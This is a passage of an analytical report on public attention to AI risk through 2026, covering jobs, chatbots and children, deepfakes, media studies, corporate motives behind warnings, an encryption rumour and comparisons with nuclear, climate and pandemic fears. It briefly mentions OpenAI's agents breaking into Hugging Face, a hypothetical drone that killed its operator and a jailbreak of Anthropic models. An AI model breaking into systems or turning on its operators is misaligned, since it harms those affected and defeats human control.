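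Defenders of such films reply that people need help imagining something that has never happened. One Norwich filmgoer said that seeing the effects of climate change made them "more real than just going down a page of statistics". Leiserowitz likewise thinks the film's main contribution was to give people pictures of what a changed climate could do. People need such pictures even more for AI risk, because a system escaping control might look like only lines of text on a screen.

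The climate studies suggest that both sides are partly right, since the same film made people more concerned and less sure that the danger was real. A more accurate film might avoid raising those doubts, but people also have to watch it. *The AI Doc* is mostly interviews with people who know the subject, and in its first two weeks it earned less than 0.25% of what *Dead Reckoning* earned worldwide.

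## What do people mean by "AI risk", and do the meanings compete?

In 2015, reporters who wrote about the dangers of AI often meant machines wiping out humanity or robots killing on a battlefield. Bias and privacy became the usual examples of harm before 2022, and data centres joined the list in 2025. By 2026, someone who told a pollster that AI was dangerous might be thinking of a lost job, a child confiding in a chatbot or a fake nude photograph. The fear of extinction grew alongside these newer worries, which suggests that one need not displace the other.

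### Jobs

Fear for jobs is at least as old as the first wave. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk from computers, and two years later Andrew Ng worried about truck drivers' jobs. ChatGPT extended the threat to people who write for a living. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in May 2023, partly over AI, and the contract they won that September limited how studios could use it.

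The next turning point came in May 2025, when Dario Amodei told *Axios* that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. That June, YouGov found workers still no more worried about their own jobs than in 2023. A year later, 27 per cent of American workers told Gallup they worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from the previous year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

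The figure was 13 per cent in 2017, according to *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), a report on the same poll by the Russian state agency Sputnik. Gallup questioned 1,200 adults between 3 and 24 August. If about half of them had jobs, the margin of error on the change is roughly five points, so the rise is probably real. The poll was also finished before Jacob Coxon's resignation in September. Among people under 45, 34 per cent were worried, compared with 19 per cent of older people. That gap fits a warning about entry-level work, though young people may simply have noticed how hard it was to get hired.

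In August 2026, TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* still described job replacement as the main fear. But most people seem to fear it for other people. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 70 per cent of Americans said AI would reduce the number of jobs, far more than the share of workers who feared for their own jobs. In Gallup's poll, more workers worried about losing benefits (33 per cent) than about becoming obsolete.

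### Children

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts. Raine's father and Garcia testified to a Senate subcommittee the following month.

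These deaths drew people's attention in a way the safety summits had not. Trippenbach and colleagues charted Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025 and found that searches for "AI suicide" peaked with the news about each boy. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter and the Bletchley Park summit, then rose after the Raine lawsuit. European rules for general-purpose AI models took effect the same month, which may explain some of that rise.

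State governments took up the issue in 2026. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". Children come first in the complaints' argument, which also covers delusions, dangerous medical advice and violence.

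### Deepfakes

A deepfake is a picture, recording or video in which AI imitates a real person. People had been making pornographic deepfakes of actresses since 2017, but two incidents in January 2024 brought the technology to a much wider public. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. A few days later, sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread so widely on X that the company temporarily blocked searches for her name.

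The robocall had the quicker legal effect. In February the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing law already banned AI-generated voices in unsolicited robocalls. A federal law against fake sexual images came in May 2025, when President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images without the subject's consent. People used Grok, the chatbot built into X, to undress women and children in photographs, causing an international outcry in January 2026.

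The European Union went further and banned the tools themselves. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has prohibited "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

### What newspapers cover

Only a small part of the news about AI's dangers is about extinction. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Mowafak Allaham and two colleagues collected English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, they identified 16,312 articles that described harm and sorted the harms into categories.

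| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Overreliance, damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Use of energy and water | 1.9% |

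The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because an article could describe several risks. Economic risks appeared in 25.3 per cent of articles, over three times as many as existential risks, even though the period included the 2023 extinction statement. Outlets on the right mentioned existential risk somewhat more often (9.1 per cent) than those on the left (6.8 per cent).

The small differences in the table mean little. The researchers checked a sample of 1,060 harms and found that GPT-4o had put about 15 per cent in a clearly wrong category. They could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and dead links. The collection also ends in the month Garcia sued Character.AI, so it misses most of the coverage of children and chatbots.

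The choice of categories also affects the result. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) studied 12,385 articles from six countries over the same period with a different list of risks. Social, economic and environmental harms came first in South Africa (44.6 per cent of articles) and the United States (37.3 per cent). Malicious use, such as disinformation and cyber attacks, came first in Britain, Australia, India and Israel. The list has no separate heading for extinction, which falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That category appeared in 20 per cent of American articles, but it also includes chatbots whose safeguards break easily. Using that figure to measure extinction coverage would give about three times the North American share in the other study.

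Readers of right-wing and left-wing American outlets could both tell a pollster that they worried about biased AI, yet want opposite remedies. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1 per cent of articles from right-wing outlets and 24.9 per cent from left-wing ones. Allaham and colleagues found that the right-wing outlets complained about Google's Gemini drawing America's founders as people of colour, or about ChatGPT favouring the left. The left-wing outlets wrote about software that rejected mortgage applicants of colour and a facial recognition match that led police to arrest a woman who was eight months pregnant.

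### Does talk of extinction crowd out other dangers?

In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. The argument for this view is that AI risks compete for attention. Parliaments and newspapers have limited room, as Hilgartner and Bosk observed. People also take cues from one another about what matters, so a dramatic danger with famous spokesmen can attract more attention and keep it, while people whom software has already wronged, and who have no famous spokesman, get less of it. This can be true even if extinction is possible and those who warn of it are sincere. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap".

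*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that critics who say talk of extinction distracts from present harms must show both that the talk caused a change, such as more hype, and that this change drew effort away from those harms. ChatGPT might have caused both the hype and the fear of extinction, without either causing the other.

Others think these concerns reinforce each other. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* says that someone who begins to worry about one danger from AI usually becomes readier to worry about the rest. The dangers themselves may also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing systems can make other existential risks worse. For instance, a society divided by AI-generated disinformation might cope badly with a pandemic.

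The best evidence about individuals comes from Hoes and Gilardi, who ran three experiments between February and June 2024, two with Americans and one with Americans and Britons. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose a prediction after seeing the answers. Participants read five headlines with opening lines, all about catastrophe, all about present harms or all about benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

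On a five-point scale, headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the 0.12-point rise was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. One result supported the critics: in the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this narrowly missed significance after the same correction. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found no such fall.

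Participants also remained more worried about present harms than about catastrophe after reading the alarming headlines, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. In that article, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title.

That caution is right, because the experiments measured concern, and crowding out is a claim about attention. Participants could rate every danger highly, but an editor with one free page has to choose which to cover. The experiments also show only how a few headlines affect a reader in the minutes after reading them.

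Google searches are a better guide to attention. A 2023 analysis tested whether searches for existential risk reduced searches for 14 other topics, including algorithmic bias, copyright, and the researchers and organisations that study present harms. It tried to control for general interest in AI, which would raise all the searches together. For ten topics, the remaining effect was indistinguishable from zero. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, and for the linguist Emily Bender, a critic of the industry, rose with searches for existential risk, while searches for copyright and AI ethics fell. All four effects were modest, at most 0.4 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much a series normally varies).

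This evidence is also weak. The calculation assumes that only general interest in AI affected both kinds of search, but a single Senate hearing could easily affect both too. Google's figures for rarely searched names are also unreliable, and searches show only what the public looked up.

Evidence from institutions on whether the meanings compete is mixed. At the Bletchley Park summit, three of the four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The British government defended this balance by saying that other bodies were already handling those problems. Biden's executive order covered both kinds of risk. Donors also kept supporting the critics. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021, and that November ten American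 foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. These grants don't show how much the critics would have received without the extinction statement. A stronger test would follow the agendas of the same committees, or the assignments of the same reporters, through several waves.

### Should campaigners talk about jobs and children instead?

Some people who fear catastrophe have concluded they should campaign on other issues. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argued in November 2025 that three years of prominent warnings had produced no mass movement. They suggested this was because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and ignore dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They admitted that nobody had tested these explanations directly on AI.

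In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans saw four messages at a time from a set of 18 and chose which would be most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed closely by those about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall, behind those about weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health. Extinction ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth of the six topics among people aged 18 to 24.

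In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Children may therefore be the better subject for a campaign. In a separate survey of five countries in June 2025, 69 per cent of parents worried about their child having a romantic relationship with an AI.

The larger hope is that anger over concrete harms will lead to laws that also guard against catastrophe. A law prompted by a teenager's suicide might require companies to test models before release, allow independent audits and pay for the damage they cause. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that legislators might pass only age limits for chatbots.

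This account reported no strong evidence in 2025 that concern about extinction was growing, but events in 2026 contradicted that. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 61 per cent of American liberals were concerned about it in 2026, up from 42 per cent in 2023. Unprompted awareness had more than doubled since April 2024. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also found growing unease in September. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) overstated the change, since the majority in the *Politico* poll included people who saw only a moderate risk. Still, people were evidently able to think about extinction. The message test had compared bare sentences, whereas Coxon's warning followed a real break-in, and an event can make an abstract danger concrete.

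But concern about extinction did not rise among conservatives. It was 45 per cent in 2023 and 44 per cent in 2026, so a fear that conservatives and liberals once shared had become mainly a liberal one. This favours campaigning on children, whom politicians of both parties want to protect. The proposal was also about action more than worry, and concrete harms had still prompted more action. By December 2026 they had led to the Take It Down Act, the European ban and suits by nine states, while the American bill to outlaw superintelligence had not passed. Some demands, such as independent safety standards for AI companies, could serve both causes. In a Quinnipiac University poll in September, 86 per cent of Americans supported such standards.

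It is less clear that laws against concrete harms lead to broader laws. The European amendment that banned nudification apps also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

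## Do warnings of catastrophe serve the companies that give them?

When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development in September 2026, both companies were considering a stock market listing. Critics have suspected a commercial motive behind such warnings since at least 2023. They make three separate accusations: that the warnings advertise how powerful the products are, that they encourage rules only large firms can afford to follow, and that they draw attention away from harms AI already does. One accusation could be true of a company without the others, and a warning could be correct even if it benefited the company in all three ways.

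### Danger as an advertisement

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. He reasons that a machine able to end civilisation should also be able to do routine work such as answering emails, though he accepts that the risks may be real. Richard Seymour adds in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that years of such talk have not hurt business. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors had similarly complained that the language of the 2023 pause letter exaggerated what the systems could do.

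In 2023, an American air force colonel described a simulated drone that killed its operator because he kept stopping it from attacking. News organisations around the world repeated the story before the colonel admitted that it was only a thought experiment. That June, the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow (2023), in *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee*, explained the story's appeal by saying that it had a "business-model". But the colonel had no AI to sell, so the episode is better evidence that people enjoy such stories than that companies profit from them. In *LLMs are real, AI is fake*, Doctorow (2026) explains the companies' warnings differently. He says that people inside the companies have frightened one another, like children holding torches under their chins, which would make their warnings mistaken but sincere.

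The claim that warnings serve as advertising would be stronger if customers or investors paid more after a warning, or if a company's marketing plans relied on fear. Serazio studied more than 70 television advertisements for AI and found themes such as efficiency and help for entrepreneurs. Companies evidently prefer to promise ordinary customers convenience. Fear may work better on investors, who care more about how powerful the technology will become.

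A reputation for building dangerous models can also hurt a company. According to Masnick, the founder of the blog Techdirt, the Trump administration put export controls on two new Anthropic models in June 2026, and the company shut off access to both. The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that Amazon had reported to the government. Officials may have reacted more strongly because Anthropic had spent months describing this class of models as unusually good at finding security flaws.

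Journalists do give the industry a lot of space. Brennen and Nielsen, in *An Industry-Led Debate*, analysed eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets in 2018. Industry prompted most of the articles and supplied more sources than any other group. The coverage often repeated companies' self-interested claims about the technology's value and presented AI as a solution to public problems. Industry's influence made the news more hopeful, as it did in the American articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied, where people with a stake in a product mostly praised it. Both studies predate the extinction statement, and a newer one would need to count executives' promises and warnings separately.

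### Rules that only large firms can afford

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) argues that letting AI's builders decide how they are governed is a more immediate danger than AI itself. In 2023, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun accused large companies of stoking fear to hold back competitors, and in 2025 Trump's adviser David Sacks made the same charge against Anthropic. The accusers had interests too. LeCun, for example, worked for Meta, which gave its models away and would have suffered under strict licensing.

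Warnings that lead to regulation could plausibly help large AI companies, because many of the costs of obeying a rule are fixed. Suppose safety audits cost $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion on AI, but 40% of the budget of one that spends $50 million. Something similar happened on the web after the European Union's privacy law took effect in 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites dropped many of their outside technology suppliers, and that Google's share of the remaining business grew.

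The companies' behaviour fits the theory less well. Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, though he wanted to spare small firms and open-source projects. *Time* then revealed that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the AI Act. OpenAI also opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and the next year Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. A company that wanted licences to keep out rivals would have kept asking for them. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Marc Andreessen's investment firm helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI laws.

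Anthropic is a better suspect, because it has kept asking for regulation. On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed federal oversight with risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and limits on the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026). Limits on pace would bind the leading companies first and give others time to catch up. They might also protect the leaders if a challenger had to satisfy the same inspectors before it had much income.

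A law's effect on small firms depends on its thresholds. California's 2025 law on catastrophic risks, which Anthropic supported, places its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the opposite of what Stoller's theory predicts. But Congress might not write an equally fair law, and voluntary pledges like those that followed Trump's meeting with executives in September let companies set many of their own terms.

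### A lesson from tobacco

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions, published a detailed version of the charge that AI companies talk about future dangers to distract from present harms. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) begins with the cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives instead point to a hypothetical catastrophe, which makes discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and makes the companies seem like the only ones able to control their creations.

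Kayser-Bril's main example is the European Union. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement and praised voluntary American rules. Kayser-Bril writes that she pushed to weaken the AI Act a few months later, but the Commission did not propose to loosen and delay parts of it until November 2025. In December 2023 negotiators agreed on the Act and added duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. The most serious threat to those duties that year came from France, Germany and Italy, which wanted to protect companies such as the French start-up Mistral from foreign competition.

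He also says that official American documents from 2016 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. The White House's main report on AI that year did describe a runaway superintelligence that might drive humans extinct, but advised that this concern should have little effect on current policy. So officials' priorities did change, as he says, but he is wrong that the idea was new to them.

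Kayser-Bril observes that even the nuclear industry always played down its catastrophic risks. If frightening people helped sales, other dangerous industries should have discovered this long ago. AI executives may have found a new sales tactic, or they may believe what they say. Internal documents settled the question of sincerity for tobacco companies by showing that they privately knew what they publicly disputed. By contrast, the comparable documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI suggest that private and public views matched. Altman's 2015 email about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI is close to his public warnings at the time, but it is weaker evidence of his motives after OpenAI became enormously valuable.

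In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) calls the executives' warnings misdirection. But he also describes a New Jersey meeting where his neighbours questioned their congresswoman about both data centres and self-improving machines. Talk of self-improving machines had not made them forget about data centres, and Hoes and Gilardi found much the same thing in their experiments.

### The encryption rumour of November 2026

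Anthropic sold its first public shares in November 2026, so investors' reactions to news about it were visible when a rumour spread soon afterwards that AI had broken the internet's encryption. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain the laboratories were "sitting on one or more bombshells" in cryptography. By the weekend people were claiming online that one of the laboratories had broken RSA, a widely used method of encryption. Musk said he had heard this too but gave no evidence, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic Didn't Crack Encryption. The NSA's 'Immediately' Rests on a Secret* (2026). A group of 21 cryptographers set up a website to review whatever was announced. Anthropic did not comment.

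On 30 November Anthropic released four papers based on the work of an unreleased model. They concern lattices, regular grids of points that underlie new American encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be ‘Nothingburger’ in a Good Way* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the company's assurance that the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems.

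The outside cryptographers agreed in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Anthropic's attack requires a large quantum computer, which nobody has built. It also outperforms older attacks only as a property of the lattice, called its degree, becomes very large. The standards keep the degree at 256 and gain strength by adding more components. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with about 300 digits, would be far too few to break the weakest version. The group still expected others to improve the attack and recommended adopting the new standards at the highest practical level of security.

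Anthropic's shares had risen 15.86 per cent that day, before the papers came out, while the Nasdaq index gained 1.45 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). The general market therefore explains little of the rise, but factors other than the rumour may also have contributed. Amodei's proposal for federal oversight came out the same day, and the shares were already recovering from a slump to well below their initial price of $83. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, attributes most of the rise to the rumour but acknowledges several causes.

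dpa-AFX's *Anthropic auf Rekordhoch* (2026) reports that the shares reached a record on Thursday 3 December. If the rumour alone had raised the price, they should have fallen once the papers disappointed people. But the day before the record, the National Security Agency (NSA) had revived the story by telling American agencies to move to quantum-resistant encryption immediately.

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci criticised the companies over the episode in a *New York Times* essay of 5 December, "The Fake A.I. Freakout We Fall for Every Time". *The 'AI Fear Arbitrage', and Who Profits from the Panic* (Parekh, 2026) quotes and summarises it. Tufekci argues that each panic leads to calls for slower development, and that the proposed rules would mainly hinder the leading companies' competitors. If Anthropic and OpenAI were truly frightened, she writes, they could slow down on their own, since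 they are in the lead. Anthropic had paused for only six weeks while asking for a law that would impose a pause of 60 to 90 days on everybody. She accuses the companies of profiting from the panics, though she does not claim to prove that they create them. She also complains that Anthropic let a rumour run while its shares rose, when one post could have ended it.

On the day her essay appeared, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported them to the American government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The laboratories had therefore been holding back something important, as rumoured, though the rumour was wrong about that Monday's papers.

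This weakens Tufekci's argument about the silence. Anthropic could have told people that the coming papers did not affect RSA, and probably should have. But a general denial that it had found flaws in current encryption would probably have been false. Both companies also moved their own deadline for replacing vulnerable systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, which creates a lot of work for them and makes a publicity stunt less likely. Raw Story's *'Take this seriously'* (2026) quotes Chris Krebs, a former head of the American cyber security agency, who thought it notable that such fierce competitors had issued a statement together. Outsiders still cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are, because the companies have not published their methods.

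The episode is also a poor test of whether warnings of extinction benefit the companies that give them, because nobody at Anthropic had warned of an encryption disaster that weekend. At most, investors rewarded the company for seeming extremely capable.

### People with nothing to sell

The fear of superintelligence is much older than the companies. The idea of runaway self-improvement dates from 1965. Altman's remark about superhuman machines, which Senator Blumenthal quoted to him in 2023, was made in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded.

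Many of the people who give these warnings have no shares that would gain from them, or have given some up. Yoshua Bengio is a university professor, Geoffrey Hinton had left Google, and Jacob Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic, though not in OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose OpenAI shares worth about $1.7 million rather than promise never to criticise the company.

Campaigners' sincerity does not rule out self-interest among the executives. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists from conviction and the bootleggers because they sold alcohol illegally. Andreessen applied the comparison to AI in 2023. Honest campaigners can help a company that wants less competition, but the comparison does not show whether they are right about the danger.

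Amodei says that if Anthropic stopped, other companies would carry on. This is a reasonable justification for continuing, but a company with no intention of stopping would give the same one.

### The money behind the alarm

The opposite accusation is that rich donors, rather than companies, paid for the alarm. Nirit Weiss-Blatt gives the largest figure in circulation, $1.6 billion, much of it from one gift of cryptocurrency, but this counts what organisations received rather than what they spent on persuading people. Individual grants are more informative. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety about $5 million in 2022, the year before the centre published the extinction statement. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that, according to *Politico*, contributed to Biden's executive order.

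Donors funded organisations that spread the warnings and advised officials. Some of these donors had also invested in the industry. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. In February 2026, Anthropic itself gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These ties are good reasons to ask who funds a campaign, but they cannot explain why Hinton changed his mind or why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

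Neither commercial interest nor donations can easily explain the waves of attention. Companies wanted customers and investors in 2024 as much as in 2023, and donors kept giving, yet talk of extinction declined. The best-supported accusation is that companies benefit when people believe their products are extraordinarily powerful. There is much less evidence that the companies' warnings have led to laws that keep out small competitors, and the least evidence that the warnings made the public forget present harms.

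## Will public attention to AI risk last through the late 2020s?

Public attention to nuclear war, climate change and pandemics has also come in surges, and experts kept warning about all three after most people had lost interest. Attention faded for different reasons in each case, so the cases suggest different futures for attention to AI risk.

### Nuclear war

American fear of nuclear war first peaked between the late 1950s and 1963. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and scientists later found radioactive strontium from such tests in children's teeth. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground.

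According to the historian Paul Boyer, 64 per cent of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 per cent did by the mid-1960s. The danger had not declined as much, since the American arsenal kept growing until 1967, when it held about 31,000 warheads. Testing also continued, but it had moved underground, out of public view, and parents no longer had to worry about radioactive fallout in milk. Boyer thought that the Vietnam War also drew activists away from the nuclear issue.

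The second peak came in the early 1980s, when relations between the superpowers worsened and both deployed new missiles. On 12 June 1982, about a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. Their movement began to shrink after President Reagan's re-election in 1984, and the arms agreements of 1987 and 1991 removed much of the remaining alarm. People had better reason to relax this time, since the number of warheads worldwide fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000 today.

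Public attention to AI risk could fall, as attention to nuclear war did after the 1963 test ban treaty. A law that required safety tests, or an American agreement with China about AI incidents, might reassure people while laboratories went on building more capable systems. But another gap of almost twenty years between peaks is unlikely, because hundreds of millions of people now use AI and notice when it changes. In the 1970s, an ordinary person could go for months without a reminder of nuclear war.

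### Climate change

Attention to climate change peaked in 1988, in 2006–2007 and in 2019. In June 1988, during a hot, dry American summer, the NASA scientist James Hansen told senators that global warming had begun. Al Gore's film and a major United Nations report drove the second peak. In September 2019, organisers counted more than 7 million people at a week of school strikes and marches. A recession followed each of the first two peaks within a few years, and COVID-19 followed the third within months.

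News coverage of global warming generally settled at a higher level after each peak, but strong public concern took almost thirty years to do the same. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who worried a great deal about global warming was down to 24 per cent in 1997. It climbed to 41 per cent in 2007 and was back at 25 per cent by 2011. Only the next rise lasted. The share reached 45 per cent in 2017 and was still around 40 per cent after the pandemic.

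Heatwaves, fires and floods helped keep public attention on climate change by giving television new pictures every year, and annual summits gave reporters a fixed date to return to the subject. Model launches, court cases and summits give AI similar occasions for coverage, but reminders of AI risk depend more on the companies. Anyone can see a flood, but the public learned how serious the Hugging Face break-in was only as OpenAI disclosed more and journalists found employees willing to talk.

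Even lasting concern did not make climate change a leading issue at elections. In an October poll, Gallup (2018) found that 53 per cent of voters considered it extremely or very important to their vote, which put it near the bottom of 12 issues. Four years later it came last, with 26 per cent calling it extremely important, according to The Dallas Express. If AI risk followed the same path, campaigners could expect decades of summits, laws and public sympathy, but few elections decided by the issue.

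### Pandemics

Interest in COVID-19 fell much faster. The share of Americans who put the disease among the country's three most serious issues was 52.1 per cent in 2022, 20.4 per cent in 2023 and 3.0 per cent in 2026, according to Research!America's *In your opinion, which of the following are the most serious issues* (2026). The available answers seem to have changed by 2026, because "political conflict" went from 27.2 per cent to zero, but COVID-19 had already fallen to 5.6 per cent in 2024.

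Part of this decline was sensible, because the question was about COVID-19, which vaccines and immunity had made much less deadly. But the next pandemic also attracted little interest. In 2021 the Center for Global Development, an American think tank, published an estimate that the chance of another pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 within 25 years was about one in two. When bird flu spread through American dairy herds in 2024 and infected dozens of people, public attention stayed far below its 2020 level.

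An AI disaster might not settle the argument about AI risk, although some people who worry about AI expect that it would. COVID-19 killed millions of people and closed schools around the world, yet most of the public had stopped treating it as a leading issue within three years. Governments adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, long after interest had gone, which fits Downs's account of surviving programmes. People might forget an AI accident just as fast if the companies repaired the fault and daily life resumed. But AI would still be part of daily life, whereas the masks and closed schools of the pandemic disappeared.

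### Where AI ranked in 2026

The US midterm elections on 3 November 2026 came eight weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so pollsters asked about priorities when AI risk was unusually prominent. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives October results from AP-NORC and Gallup. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) describes the leading issues in the Gallup poll.

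Three other surveys date from the spring. *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Gracia and Shepard, 2026) reports Pew Research Center's list of national problems. *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (Marketplace, 2026) covers Chapman University's annual survey of fears. In *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (Punchbowl News, 2026), senior congressional staff predicted what voters would care about most.

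| Survey | What people chose or rated | Top answers | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, April (Gracia and Shepard) | Very big problems for the country | Money in politics 74%, health care costs 73% | Not on the list of 13 |
| Chapman, spring (Marketplace) | What they fear | Corrupt officials 1st, another world war 2nd | Harm to politics 3rd, harm to the economy 7th |
| Congressional staff, April (Punchbowl News) | Voters' likely top three issues | Inflation 93%, the economy 74% | 6%, including data centres |
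| AP-NORC, 8–12 October (EconoTimes) | Most important issues for their vote | The economy 85%, cost of living 84% | 35% |
| Gallup, 1–19 October (Saad, EconoTimes) | Issues extremely important to their vote | The economy and health care 50% each | Data-centre construction 30% |

Pew's survey did not offer AI as an answer, so AI had no rank. The omission is a sign of AI's low political standing in the spring, since pollsters tend to choose problems that politicians already argue about. Climate change was on the list, at 39 per cent. Gallup's 30 per cent refers to the construction of data centres, which plenty of people oppose without fearing AI itself, so it does not measure concern about extinction.

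AP-NORC's 35 per cent is the best single figure for AI's place in the election, but respondents could name several issues. The shares for the economy, the cost of living, health care, the Iran war and AI add up to 337 per cent, so people named more than three issues each on average, and far fewer than a third of Americans can have put AI first.

AI ranks much higher in Chapman's survey, and this was the first year any fear about AI reached the top ten. Fear of AI harming the environment ranked about 19th, and fears of AI replacing people at work and damaging relationships were in the top 25. Americans were more afraid of AI's effect on politics than of climate change. The leading AI fears concern harm to institutions rather than extinction. Chapman collected the answers before the Hugging Face break-in, so the September surge did not affect them.

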